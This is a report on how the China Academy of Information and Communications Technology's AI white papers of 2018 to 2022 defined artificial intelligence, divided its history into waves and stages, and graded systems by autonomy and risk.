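# How CAICT's Artificial Intelligence White Papers Defined AI and Its Stages of Development, 2018–2022

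## CAICT and its white papers on artificial intelligence

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Between 2018 and 2022 it published white papers on artificial intelligence (AI), some surveying the field and others covering a single theme such as security. To write them, CAICT's researchers had to decide, at least for working purposes, what counts as AI, how the field had developed and how far existing systems were from human-like intelligence. Their answers matter partly because CAICT also helps draft Chinese AI policy. The two general papers, from 2018 and 2022, were published more than three years apart, and the technology changed quickly in that time.

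Readers of the papers need to know several terms. Deep learning means training neural networks, which are mathematical models made of many layers of adjustable values, on large amounts of data. Weak AI (弱人工智能) performs particular tasks, such as recognising a face or transcribing speech. Strong AI (强人工智能) would have human-like intelligence. A specialised system is competent at one kind of task, while a general system is competent at many.

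### CAICT and the industry ministry

CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a guide to its products and services, gives the institute's formal status as a research institution directly under the ministry (直属科研事业单位). The term 事业单位 covers public bodies that provide services such as research or teaching, as distinct from government departments and companies. CAICT's slogan begins with "national high-end professional think tank", and CSET (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also calls it a think tank under the ministry. *Original Source*, a short profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes CAICT as a research institution at the ministry and, in quotation marks, a "think tank" that frequently publishes white papers.

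CAICT is more involved in making policy than a think tank in the usual sense, which comments on policy from outside. It reports that since 2013 it has led the supporting work on drafting 17 national-level documents and 112 ministerial ones. It says the policies it supported include the State Council's AI development plan and the ministry's three-year action plan for AI. CAICT also set up the China AI Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟), which co-authored its 2018 development white paper. Because of this link, and because the two bodies share a street address in Beijing, the alliance's co-authorship is weak evidence of an independent second opinion.

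In the same guide, CAICT also advertises AI policy research, industry planning and tests of "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能), its term for methods that make AI stable, explainable, private, fair and accountable in practice. The guide is dated July 2021, the month in which CAICT published a white paper on trustworthy AI. Because CAICT offers these tests, it has some interest in how people define trustworthiness, including in the later papers that discuss it.

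### What standing the papers have

CAICT's white papers are research publications, although in many countries a white paper is a statement of the government's intended policy. The clearest evidence is in the texts. CAICT's *人工智能发展白皮书* (2018), the industry applications volume of its AI Development White Paper, opens with a copyright notice in which its two authors ask anyone who reprints the text to credit them. It closes with suggestions that include building platforms for AI safety testing and doing more research on privacy legislation, which a body with the power to legislate would have little reason to recommend. The prefaces to CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022) end by inviting criticism and corrections from readers.

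Some policy databases blur the distinction between CAICT's white papers and government policy. Digital Policy Alert's entry *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* correctly identifies CAICT as a think tank of the ministry, but lists the paper as a design requirement "adopted" at the level of central government. The paper imposed no rules on AI design, yet a reader who relied on that classification alone would conclude that China had imposed some in July 2021. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator is less misleading. It lists *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025) among policy initiatives, but its description attributes the text to a state think tank.

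The white papers keep close to official language. In the 2018 preface, CAICT and the alliance quote Xi Jinping's report to the 19th Party Congress on joining AI to the "real economy". In the 2021 preface, CAICT and its co-author quote Xi's call, at a Politburo study session in October 2018, for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable. The 2022 preface places CAICT's survey at the start of the 14th Five-Year Plan. The papers are thus good evidence of how specialists close to the ministry described AI at a given date, but much weaker evidence of what the state had decided.

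### The papers and their dates

Six papers make up the core of the record. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English version of one of them, the AI security white paper, as *Translation* (2019).

| Date | Title | Authors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | AI Security White Paper (人工智能安全白皮书) | CAICT, in DigiChina's translation | Security risks of AI, its uses in security work, and how to manage both |
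| 2018, month unconfirmed | AI Development White Paper, Technical Architecture (人工智能发展白皮书 技术架构篇) | CAICT and the China AI Industry Alliance | Technical companion to the industry volume |
| December 2018 | AI Development White Paper, Industry Applications (人工智能发展白皮书 产业应用篇) | CAICT and the China AI Industry Alliance | Survey of AI platforms, products and uses, with forecasts and suggestions |
| 2020, unconfirmed | AI Governance White Paper (人工智能治理白皮书) | CAICT; any co-authors unconfirmed | Governance of AI |
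| 9 July 2021 | White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (可信人工智能白皮书) | CAICT and JD Explore Academy | Turning agreed principles into technical and industrial practice |
| 12 April 2022 | Artificial Intelligence White Paper (人工智能白皮书) | CAICT alone | Survey of AI policy, technology, applications and governance |

Two of these dates are uncertain. In the industry volume, CAICT and the alliance present the 2018 AI Development White Paper as their first joint release and identify this volume as its industry part, but they give no month for the technical volume. It is therefore unclear which volume appeared first, and a firmer date would be needed to argue that one corrected or refined the other. The governance paper is usually dated 2020, but it is missing from CSET's list of notable translations, and CAICT's catalogues for 2023 and 2024 start too late to confirm the year.

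JD Explore Academy, the co-author of the 2021 paper, is a think tank under the e-commerce company JD. Its link to a company suits the paper's focus on industry. CAICT and the academy started from the view that governments already agreed on broad principles, such as those the G20 countries adopted in June 2019, and that industry now had to build them into products.

The first of the two general papers, the industry volume, is a market survey. It has 47 numbered pages, of which about the first three and the last five discuss AI as such. In the rest, CAICT and the alliance cover chips, software, robots, voice assistants, medicine, schools, traffic and banking. They put China's AI market in 2017 at 23.74 billion yuan, 67 per cent more than the year before. Their remarks on the nature of AI were a preamble to this survey, so not every phrase reflects long theoretical debate. In the broader 2022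 paper, CAICT covered government policy and governance as well as technology and applications, and argued that AI had entered a new stage.

The complete industry volume is available in Chinese, and the full 2021 and 2022 papers are available both in Chinese and in CSET's English translations. For the security paper, DigiChina links to the complete Chinese original but translates only excerpts. It keeps the heading of the opening part, on AI's basic theory and development process, but omits the text beneath it. A definition of AI or a scheme of stages would most naturally appear there, so the lack of either in the English excerpts is not evidence that CAICT's security team offered none. The translated recommendations do include a brief hope that AI would move from specialised towards general intelligence.

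### Whether the series was annual

CAICT habitually puts years in the titles of its papers, including those on narrow subjects, such as *手机人工智能技术与应用白皮书* (2019), on AI in mobile phones, and *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* (2022), on the software toolkits developers use to build and train models. The years can make CAICT's AI papers look like a yearly series, but the title "Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)" does not imply that there was one for 2021.

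CAICT sometimes states explicitly that a white paper belongs to a series. In the preface to its *云计算发展白皮书* (August 2018), on cloud computing, it counts the paper as its fourth on the subject, after papers in 2012, 2014 and 2016. Nothing comparable links the general AI papers. In December 2018 CAICT and the alliance spoke of a first joint release, which leaves open whether they planned a second. In April 2022 CAICT published without the alliance and dropped "development" (发展) from the title, and the preface mentions no earlier edition.

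CAICT's own catalogues give little support to the idea of an annual series. Its *Collection of 2023 white papers* has 22 titles, on subjects from blockchains to county-level industry, but no general paper on AI. Its *Collection of 2024 white papers*, last updated in September 2024, has four titles, none of them on AI. Both collections cover cloud computing. However, these lists are evidence only about whether there was an annual series after 2022, and the 2023 list seems to be incomplete. BestHub, a website for software developers, reports that CAICT released a white paper on trusted AI with Tsinghua University and Ant Group in Shanghai on 7 July 2023, but the catalogue does not include it. If the report is right, a paper's absence from the catalogue does not prove that CAICT never published it.

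There is even less evidence for 2019, 2020 and 2021. The known papers from those years are thematic: mobile phones in June 2019, governance probably in 2020, and trustworthy AI in July 2021. CSET's list of seven Chinese white papers includes three from CAICT, of which only the April 2022 paper is general. But CSET chose the papers it thought most noteworthy, so its list does not rule out a general CAICT paper from 2019 to 2021, though none has been confirmed. CAICT's general views can therefore be compared mainly at two dates, December 2018 and April 2022. A difference in wording between the two shows that CAICT's language changed in that period, but not that it changed steadily from year to year, and some of the difference may come from the change of authors and scope.

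The thematic papers only partly fill the gap. The 2019 phone paper studies one industry looking for new growth, and the framework paper of 26 February 2022 came out less than seven weeks before the general one. In 2018, besides the development white paper, CAICT published another broad work on AI, the *2018 世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书*, a "blue book" on the world AI industry that combined the institute's text with separate analysis from the research company Gartner. The industry volume cites it for market figures on computer vision.

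### The standardisation papers of CESI

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI, 中国电子技术标准化研究院), which works on technical standards under the same ministry as CAICT, also published white papers on AI in these years. Its AI papers of January 2018 and July 2021 are easy to mistake for CAICT's, and the second came out only twelve days after CAICT's 2021 paper on trustworthy AI. CAICT's AI Security White Paper of 2018 also has nearly the same name as CESI's AI Security Standardization White Paper of November 2019. CSET's English version of CESI's 2021 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 edition)* (2021), includes CAICT in its opening list of organisations, alongside companies such as Tencent and Baidu.

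The two sets of papers have quite different purposes. CESI (2018) set out to design a system of AI standards and to identify which standards China needed soonest. It states that it was not intended as a comprehensive review of the technology or the industry. A department of the Standardization Administration of China served as its "guidance unit" (指导单位), which gave the paper a more direct tie to a regulator than any that CAICT claims in the prefaces of its 2018 and 2022 papers.

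The confusion matters most for definitions. CESI's 2018 paper has sections on the history and concept of AI, so a definition that a later writer credits to "the 2018 Chinese white paper" could come from either institute. The Chinese title usually shows which institute published the paper, since CESI's titles include the word 标准化 ("standardisation").

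## What the papers counted as artificial intelligence

The fullest known definition of AI in CAICT's papers is on the first page of the 2018 industry volume, after a short history of tools from the pyramid builders' levers to the electronic computer. CAICT and the alliance write that people once thought a computer could only carry out tasks its programmers had written out. Later, they write, some proposed that a computer could simulate human thinking and "think independently", and Alan Turing called such a computer a "learning machine".

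The definition contrasts AI with traditional computing, in which a machine calculates or controls something according to a set program (既定的程序). AI can mean using machines to continually sense and simulate human thought processes, so that machines reach or even exceed human intelligence. CAICT and the alliance add that AI applications are generally self-learning (自学习), self-organising (自组织), self-adapting (自适应) and self-acting (自行动), and that the effect is close to that of biological intelligence.

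Both sentences contain a hedge, "can be understood as" (可以理解为) in one and "it is generally held" (通常认为) in the other. The passage is therefore closer to a loose explanation than to a rule for deciding hard cases.

### The definition clause by clause

Taken literally, the contrast with a set program would exclude every AI system, because neural networks also run on code that people wrote. CESI's 2018 paper likewise describes AI systems as working by program logic or algorithms that humans set, and their essence as computation. The two institutes can both be right if a "set program" means that a person has written the rule leading from input to answer. This would include a spam filter with a hand-written list of forbidden words, but not one that learns from examples which words matter.

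The next clause is ambiguous. In the Chinese sentence, "sense" and "simulate" share one object, human thought processes, but most machines cannot sense thought. The clause probably means that they sense their surroundings and simulate thought. "Processes" also implies that the machine should work somewhat as a mind does, whereas the remark about biological intelligence requires only a similar effect. CAICT and the alliance do not choose between these standards, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a system that reaches the same answers as a person in a different way.

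Reaching or exceeding human intelligence could be a result that AI must achieve or an aim that it may fall far short of. The second reading fits the 2018 volume much better. If AI had to match the whole range of human abilities, no system at the time would have qualified, since CAICT and the alliance describe human-like AI as far off in the same volume. They use nearly the same wording for computer vision, which they describe as perceiving and understanding images so as to match or surpass human visual intelligence. A system could meet that standard because it covers only one faculty.

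CAICT and the alliance do not explain the four traits. On an ordinary reading, a self-learning system improves from data, a self-organising one arranges its own internal structure, a self-adapting one adjusts to new conditions, and a self-acting one acts without step-by-step instruction. Near the end of the volume, they describe the traits as a source of uncertain risk. They argue that makers specify all the functions of a traditional industrial product, but not all those of a system with these traits. Their examples are driverless cars in unusual weather, a robot that caused casualties at a Volkswagen factory in 2015, and a service robot that injured someone in China in 2016. They do not indicate that either robot had learned or adapted, so those two cases are weak evidence that the traits were to blame.

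### Three test cases

What the definition covers depends on how one reads it, as three kinds of system show. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as written rules, such as "if these symptoms are present, suspect this disease". An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. A large pretrained model is a very large neural network that developers train on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. The 2018 volume does not discuss such models, so this report applies its definition to them in hindsight.

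| Part of the 2018 definition | Rule-based expert system | Image classifier | Large pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from a set program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senses its surroundings | Usually not; a user enters the facts | Yes, through images | Only through the data it receives |
| Simulates human thought | Yes, a specialist's reasoning | Doubtful | In its results; doubtful as a process |
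| Aims to match or exceed human intelligence | In one field | In one task | Across many tasks |
| Self-learning | No | During training | During training |
| Self-organising | No | Partly | Partly |
| Self-adapting | No | Only with retraining | To a limited extent |
| Self-acting | No | No | Not by itself |

Expert systems are hard to fit into the definition. CAICT and the alliance count them as AI and credit them with taking the field from theory into practical use, but these systems follow rules that people wrote. An expert system chooses which rules to apply and in what order, but it doesn't learn from using them. It qualifies as AI under the clause on simulating thought. The definition can therefore cover AI's history only if a system doesn't have to satisfy every clause.

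The volume's discussion of knowledge graphs (databases of things and the relations between them) supports this looser reading. CAICT and the alliance list them among AI's basic products. They note that people compiled early examples such as WordNet and Cyc by hand, but still credit this work with giving machines the ability to judge and reason.

The image classifier passes the test that the expert system fails, because no programmer writes down what a cat looks like. It is also the strongest candidate for having outperformed people at something. CAICT and the alliance report that the error rate in the last ImageNet classification contest, in 2017, fell to 2.25 per cent across 1,000 categories, which they describe as far better than the human eye. An error here means that the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. But elsewhere in the volume they compare deep learning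 to a conditioned reflex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simulates thought.

A classifier also lacks some of the four traits. People usually label its training pictures, and its internal values normally stay fixed once training ends. It also does not act on what it recognises. During the National Day holiday in 2017, a face-recognition system in Tiananmen Square picked out faces, but police officers did the checking. According to CAICT and the alliance, the system raised more than 90 alarms, which led to over 60 effective checks and more than 50 correct matches.

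Large pretrained models fit the definition better than classifiers do, though still imperfectly. In 2022 CAICT described a series of these models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The early ones learned only from text, while later ones handled text, images and speech together. They learn largely from unlabelled data, and some can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, which is a modest form of adaptation. Whether they simulate human thought depends on whether that means producing similar effects or using a similar process. A model that learns by predicting the next word may write like a person without reasoning like one, so it meets the first standard more clearly than the second.

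The 2018 volume surveys some products that fall outside its definition of AI. CAICT and the alliance count wearables such as pedometers as smart devices, and say that the core functions of health bracelets are counting steps and monitoring sleep. They also include fingerprint readers, which compare a print with a stored template. Yet they define an AI chip narrowly, as one that speeds up deep learning. Some of this breadth carries over into their market figures, which therefore do not measure only the sales of systems that learn, adapt and act for themselves. The largest segment, computer vision, includes biometric recognition and made up 34.9 per cent of China's AI market in 2017.

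### CESI's definition and the other 2018 papers

CESI had published a more formal definition eleven months before the industry volume. It defined AI as the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use digital computers, or machines they control, to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence. These systems sense their environment, acquire knowledge and use it to obtain the best results.

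CESI first reviews rival definitions, and its own wording seems to combine several of them. It cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica for the restriction to digital computers and the robots they control. It quotes Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, for the phrase about simulating, extending and expanding human intelligence and for the list of theories, methods, technologies and application systems. The phrase "best results" resembles "systems that act rationally", a category in a textbook classification CESI also cites. CESI's definition omits Baidu Baike's description of AI as "a new technical science".

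CESI's definition thus covers a body of knowledge, a set of techniques and the systems built with them. In the industry volume, CAICT and the alliance are less consistent about whether AI is a science, a technology or a kind of system. They date the birth of "AI science" to 1956, but call AI a frontier technology in the preface. Their definition describes an activity, using machines to do something, and they attribute the four traits to applications.

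The two definitions also treat the test cases differently. CESI does not contrast AI with programmed machines, and it expects learning and adaptation only "in ideal circumstances". Expert systems therefore fit its definition easily, since they use knowledge to reach a result, even though people must supply that knowledge. CESI also does not set matching or exceeding humans as a goal. It describes AI as something people design to serve people and extend their abilities, which makes it sound more like a tool than a possible rival.

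There is less evidence for CAICT's other 2018 papers. It is unconfirmed whether the technology volume or the untranslated opening of the security white paper defines AI. In the part of the security paper that DigiChina translated, CAICT's security team describes AI in passing, as part of an argument about risk. The team writes that AI can "simulate human intelligence and substitute for the human brain", credits it with autonomous learning, intelligent decision-making and automatic control, and calls it a "strategic and transformative information technology". The security paper therefore shares the ideas of simulation and autonomy with the 2018 paper discussed above, but labels AI a technology more clearly.

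### The 2022 paper and AI's role

The running text of the 2022 white paper contains no formal definition of AI. CAICT opens the first chapter by calling AI an emerging strategic technology that will lead the future, and an important force behind a new round of technological revolution and industrial change. The first description follows the July 2017 development plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, which called AI "a strategic technology leading the future" (引领未来的战略性技术). CAICT added little more than the word "emerging" (新兴).

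Later in the paper CAICT calls algorithms, computing power and data the "three carriages" (三驾马车) of AI's development, a Chinese idiom for three main driving forces. In 2018 CAICT and the alliance had already credited the same three with the AI boom of the time. These three factors explain why AI advances, but they cannot be used to identify AI, because a weather simulation also needs all three. They also suit deep learning better than older methods such as expert systems, which consist mainly of knowledge. Cai Zixing and Cai Yufeng add knowledge as a fourth element in *人工智能学科体系的构建与探讨* (2024), an article on AI as an academic discipline. CAICT does discuss knowledge in 2022, but under the headings of algorithms and data.

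Parts of the 2018 definition survive in other forms. CAICT drops the list of four traits but proposes sorting AI systems by autonomy, into those that assist human intelligence, those that combine human and machine intelligence, and those that are fully autonomous. Self-action, a general trait of AI applications in 2018, has in effect become a matter of degree. CAICT also still compares AI with humans, but now when reporting results. It writes that deep learning has passed human recognition levels in vision, speech and language processing.

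Describing AI by its role has practical advantages. The description does not depend on one technique, so CAICT need not revise it when new methods appear. It does not exclude expert systems or commit CAICT to human-level intelligence as the field's goal. Officials deciding what to fund may also find AI's expected effect on industry more useful than an account of simulated thought.

Nobody can use this description to decide what is AI. Quantum computing could also be called a strategic technology, and CAICT mentions it beside AI among American research priorities. This problem matters most in CAICT's governance proposals, which sort AI systems into the three classes of autonomy and divide each class into three levels of risk. CAICT criticises existing laws and policies for requiring such grading without giving principles for it, or for relying on lists of typical systems. But its own scheme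 has no test for whether a product is an AI system. A bank that screens loan applicants with hand-written rules could not tell from the paper whether the scheme covers its software.

CAICT does not explain why its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) leaves out a definition. In the preface, it concedes that "we need to further deepen our understanding of AI", but as a general apology for shortcomings. CAICT may have expected its readers to know what AI was by 2022, or a definition may have been less useful in a paper about trends in policy, technology and governance. The alliance was not a co-author, which may also have contributed. So could the difficulty of agreeing on a definition, since Cai and Cai still reported in 2024 that AI had no unified one.

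A general turn towards official language is a less convincing explanation, because in 2018 CAICT was already describing AI by its role. In the preface to its blue book of that year, CAICT calls AI the core driving force of a new technological revolution, and its 2019 white paper on AI data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, opens in similar terms. In the preface to the industry volume, CAICT and the alliance compare AI to water, electricity and coal as a source of power for every industry, but they still define it a few pages later.

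## How the papers divided AI's development into stages

In December 2018 CAICT and the China AI Industry Alliance divided AI's past into three waves, which they dated mainly by events in research. In April 2022 CAICT described a new stage that AI was just entering. It defined this stage mainly by the conditions for putting AI to use, such as whether companies could build it into products efficiently and whether people could trust it. The new stage falls within the last of the three waves.

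### The three waves of 2018

The industry volume covers AI's history in little more than a page. CAICT and the alliance count three "high tides of development" (发展高潮) since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where researchers proposed the concept of AI.

| Wave | Main events | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to the 1970s | Arthur Samuel proposes machine learning (1959); expert systems appear (late 1970s) | Samuel's proposal |
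| 1980s to the 1990s | Multilayer neural networks, and backpropagation, which trains them by passing errors back through the layers; better expert systems; IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion (1997) | Research projects backed by the United States and Japan |
| 2000s onward | Geoffrey Hinton proposes deep learning (2006); speech and image recognition become much more accurate | Joint progress in algorithms, data and computing power |

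The first wave is attributed to an idea, the second to government support, and the third to several technical trends at once. These causes are too different to give a common rule for recognising the start of another wave. CAICT and the alliance also do not explain why a wave ends. They record that computers built for the programming language LISP failed because they were costly and hard to maintain, but they do not say that this failure ended a wave. The three periods run end to end, so every decade since 1956 belongs to a high tide. Many other histories of AI include "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, in the 1970s and again around 1990.

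Some of the examples fit their periods badly. Samuel made his proposal three years after the start of the wave it is supposed to have set off. CAICT and the alliance place the design of the LISP language in the second wave, but John McCarthy designed it in 1958. Deep Blue won mainly by searching huge numbers of chess positions, so its victory owed little to the advances in neural networks listed for the same period.

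Expert systems are the hardest to place in these stages. In 2018 CAICT and the alliance dated AI's move from theory into practice to the appearance of expert systems at the end of the 1970s. But they put that appearance at the end of the first wave rather than the start of the second, which they attributed to the American and Japanese projects. In 2022 CAICT dated the move into practice some three decades later, writing that only in the past ten years had AI truly gone from the laboratory to industry on a large scale. Both statements can be true because the 2022 claim required widespread use, whereas the existence of a few useful systems had been enough for the 2018 claim.

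### Other stages in the papers of 2017 to 2019

CAICT's other papers from these years also refer to waves. In DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), CAICT's security team mentions public concern about safety and ethics in "each wave of AI development". CAICT's 2019 paper on data security says AI was entering a new wave of development (新的发展浪潮). But none of these other papers is confirmed to have counted three waves. The English excerpts omit the security paper's history, and the periods in the 2018 technology volume are unconfirmed.

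The phrase "new stage" was in official use well before 2022. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) said that AI's development "has entered a new stage". The signs it listed were mostly technical: deep learning, integration across fields, collaboration between people and machines, swarm intelligence (many people or machines working on a problem together) and autonomous control. In 2018, CAICT's security team urged China to take the initiative in international competition "in the new stage of AI development" (DigiChina's translation), in a sentence that closely follows one in the plan.

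The industry volume's preface mentions the plan, but CAICT and the alliance still divided AI's history into waves. CAICT announced a "new stage" in April 2022, almost five years after the plan used the phrase. It described the stage differently and did not explain how it related to the one in the plan.

The industry volume also contains a small scheme based on use. CAICT and the alliance divide the merging of AI with finance into three stages:

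1. Banks and other firms borrow mature AI tools from other fields to speed up particular steps.
2. They adopt AI on their own initiative, often through outside suppliers, because applying models directly creates compliance risks.
3. AI becomes central to how the industry creates value, and financial supervision becomes automated as well.

CAICT judged in 2018 that most financial applications still combined people and machines, with AI in a supporting role. So it was already marking stages of progress by how AI was deployed, but only for one industry.

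### The three dimensions of 2022

In the preface to the 2022 paper, CAICT writes that AI "has gradually entered a new stage" and that three "coordinates" will define its next direction: technological innovation, engineering practice, and trustworthiness and safety. CAICT gives no starting date for this stage. In the body of the paper, it writes that AI is "beginning to step into" (开始迈入) the stage, which it sums up as driven by innovation, deepening in application and regulated in its development (创新驱动、应用深化、规范发展).

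A diagram in the paper shows how AI has advanced along each dimension since the current wave began. In the accompanying text, CAICT fills in the three lines of development:

- **Technological innovation** runs from the breakthrough of deep learning, through more powerful and more varied chips, to large pretrained models.
- **Engineering practice** begins with software frameworks such as Caffe, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, which spare developers from dealing with the details of hardware and operating systems. It continues with tools for preparing data and for training, running and monitoring models. CAICT expects these to replace a "small workshop" way of working, in which a team builds each project separately.
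- **Trustworthiness and safety** begins with academic research, gains international backing through the G20's AI principles of June 2019, and leads to companies' efforts to apply those principles throughout a system's life.

CAICT does not draw a sharp boundary between the new stage and what came before. It concedes that work on all three dimensions began long ago and never stopped, and says that engineering and trust now matter more. The 2018 paper, which CAICT produced with the alliance, supports this by dating the open-source release of Caffe to 2013, TensorFlow to 2015 and PaddlePaddle to 2016. It treated such frameworks as something companies competed over, comparable to Google's Android system for phones. By 2022, CAICT was presenting the same frameworks as the beginning of a line of development. The new stage therefore partly reinterprets events that CAICT had already described.

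CAICT supports its claim with two further shifts. The first is from "usable" (可用) to "easy to use" (好用), which can also mean "works well". CAICT sees this shift in many practical settings and credits it to better technology, better engineering and supporting management systems. It gives no example at that point, but the voice assistants described in the 2018 volume were usable without being easy to use. CAICT and the alliance put the accuracy of speech recognition at 95 per cent, but noise still interfered with it, it worked only at close range, and few people kept using voice assistants, including Siri.

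The other shift is from "AI+" to "+AI". In 2018 CAICT and the alliance used "AI+" for applications that extend AI into fields such as medicine and transport. One of their examples was an AI company that moved from Beijing to Chengdu to work closely with a single hospital. In 2022 CAICT wrote that the emphasis was shifting to "+AI", in which established industries add AI to their own work and may even lead its development. It expected the leading organisations in each field to supply AI solutions to the rest.

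But the 2018 volume already contains such cases. CAICT and the alliance report that more than half of the research staff at Philips, a maker of medical equipment, worked on software, and that most of them also did AI research. CAICT's 2022 claim is therefore about which pattern was becoming dominant, though CAICT gives no figures for how common either pattern was.

### How trust became part of the scheme

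CAICT was concerned about safety in 2018 but did not yet use it to define a stage of AI's development. In the industry volume's closing suggestions, CAICT and the alliance ask suppliers to reduce hazards through better technology, more training data and safety tests.

The third dimension developed between 2019 and 2021. CAICT reports that the alliance issued a self-discipline pact for the industry in 2019 and guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2020. The alliance also published its first assessments of commercial products, covering 16 systems from 11 companies. In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy published the white paper on trustworthy AI, which named stability, explainability and fairness as the central issues. MacroPolo (2021) described it as China's first high-profile white paper on the subject, in a field where most initiatives had originated in the United States or Europe.

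In the 2021 preface, CAICT and the academy write that AI "is still in a stage of rapid development" and treat trust as an urgent task within that stage, without introducing a new one. Nine months later, CAICT cited that paper and made trust one of the three things that define the stage AI has reached. The change also made CAICT's own testing work part of the history of the field.

The third dimension marks AI's development more by what people demand of it than by what it has achieved. CAICT reports that methods for explaining a model's decisions are still at an early stage and that the technical risks of deep learning are growing. It also notes that stability, fairness and explainability can conflict, so improving one alone may harm another. CAICT does not explain how to judge a system's overall progress on this dimension when that happens.

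### What it takes to enter a new stage

Neither paper begins a new stage when AI passes a test of ability, though both include results that could have served as such a test. In 2018, CAICT and the alliance called Deep Blue's victory a milestone but placed it partway through a wave. In 2022, CAICT used deep learning's lead over people in recognition tasks to describe the current wave, not to show that the new stage had arrived.

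Tests with clearer boundaries between stages existed. For driverless cars, CAICT and the alliance borrow a scale from the American road safety agency. They report that cars at its second level, which assist a driver, were in mass production, while higher levels were still experimental. The State Council's 2017 plan set targets for the whole field, based on the value of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. These are economic goals, which the industry could meet by selling more of the same products.

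Neither scheme includes a test of AI's abilities, which would be hard to devise for so varied a field, and each suits its paper without one. Readers of a market survey could learn from the waves why AI was booming, and companies and officials could learn from the three dimensions what to work on. But without a test, nobody could show either scheme to be wrong. CAICT's 2022 paper, for example, sets no level of engineering or trust that AI must reach to enter a new stage, so it gives no way to check a critic's claim that AI had not entered one.

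### Perceptual and cognitive intelligence

The 2022 paper contains two other orderings that a reader could mistake for historical stages. One runs from perceptual intelligence (感知智能), which is the ability to recognise images and speech, to cognitive intelligence (认知智能), which is the ability to reason and decide using knowledge. For example, a system would use perceptual intelligence to spot a shadow on a scan, and cognitive intelligence to weigh the shadow against the patient's history and choose the next test.

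CAICT calls "knowledge computing" an important attempt to move AI from the first stage to the second. It involves collecting knowledge, putting it into a form machines can use, such as a knowledge graph, and combining it with what a system learns from data. CAICT expects this to help with decisions where information is incomplete or conditions keep changing.

This ordering is by function and does not match the order in which AI developed. Expert systems reasoned with written rules long before computers could recognise images well. Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020), of Tsinghua University, divide the field by method in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), an article that CAICT cites in its discussion of knowledge. Symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules, dominated until the 1980s. Connectionism, the approach behind neural networks, developed gradually from the 1990s and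 reached its height early in this century. They argue that each approach imitates only one side of the human mind, and that a third generation must join the two.

By that account, the move to cognitive intelligence is partly a return to older concerns with newer tools. Zhang and colleagues also want the third generation to be explainable, robust and trustworthy, which are close to the qualities in CAICT's third dimension. They expect these qualities to come from a new kind of AI, whereas CAICT also relies on company management, standards and regulation.

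### The grid of autonomy and risk

CAICT also proposed grading AI systems by autonomy and risk. The risk level, from medium or low to ultra-high, depends on a system's importance and the harm it could do. Together, the two scales form a grid of nine cells, for which CAICT gives no examples. The table shows where three products might go.

| | Medium or low risk | High risk | Ultra-high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
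| Assists human intelligence | Diagnostic aid, if a doctor's check lowers the rating | Diagnostic aid, if the harm from a missed tumour sets the rating | – |
| Human–machine hybrid | – | Diagnostic aid that chooses which images a doctor sees; taxi with remote operators | – |
| Fully autonomous | Robot vacuum cleaner | Driverless taxi, if the harm from one crash sets the rating | Driverless taxi, if a fault across a whole fleet sets the rating |

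Systems in the grid's more autonomous classes are not necessarily more advanced. The vacuum cleaner belongs in the most autonomous class because it finds its own way around a room, but it is a much simpler machine than many diagnostic aids. In 2018 CAICT and the alliance did expect autonomy to increase over time. They forecast that hybrid systems would become the typical form of AI and that machines would gradually take over more of the work. In 2022 CAICT used similar categories only to sort systems existing at the same time.

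The diagnostic aid is hard to place on either scale. The AI company in Chengdu and its partner hospital trained a prototype for examining the digestive tract on 200,000 cases, and CAICT and the alliance report 93.9 per cent accuracy in its initial diagnosis of tumours. The prototype assists if a doctor also examines every image, but "hybrid" seems a better description if it filters the images first, because the doctor then never sees some of its mistakes. CAICT does not define the line between the two classes or say whether to judge harm before or after allowing for the doctor's check.

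Rating the taxi as medium or low risk is hard to defend, because CAICT itself describes an attack in which altered markings on a stop sign lead a self-driving system to read it as a speed limit. But it is unclear whether the risk is high or ultra-high, since CAICT doesn't say how many deaths or how much disruption to a city the top level requires. The taxi's class is also uncertain if control-room staff can stop the car, because CAICT does not specify how much human involvement makes a system a hybrid.

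## Narrow, general and strong AI in the papers

Near the end of the 2018 industry volume, CAICT and the China AI Industry Alliance used the terms weak and strong AI in concluding that AI was nowhere near human-like intelligence. CAICT dropped both terms from its 2022 paper, and by December 2024 it was writing that AI had begun to move toward general intelligence.

### The 2018 argument

CAICT and the alliance write that "some people" (有人) divide AI into weak, strong and super AI. They don't say who these people are, define super AI or mention it again. They class deep learning as weak AI because it can only build a shallow conditioned reflex (条件反射) in a machine. They regard strong AI, which has human-like intelligence, as AI in the true sense, but see "no glimmer" of it (没有任何曙光).

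A conditioned reflex is a learned link between a stimulus and a response, such as a dog salivating at a bell that has always come before food. On this view, developers train a neural network on large amounts of data until it responds correctly in one class of tasks. The network lacks the flexibility and logic of human intelligence and cannot infer other cases from one (举一反三), so it performs poorly in complicated situations. CAICT and the alliance thought machine translation, for example, was useful for travel and simple business talk but struggled with complex sentences that depend on background, partly because it lacked a good translator's experience of life.

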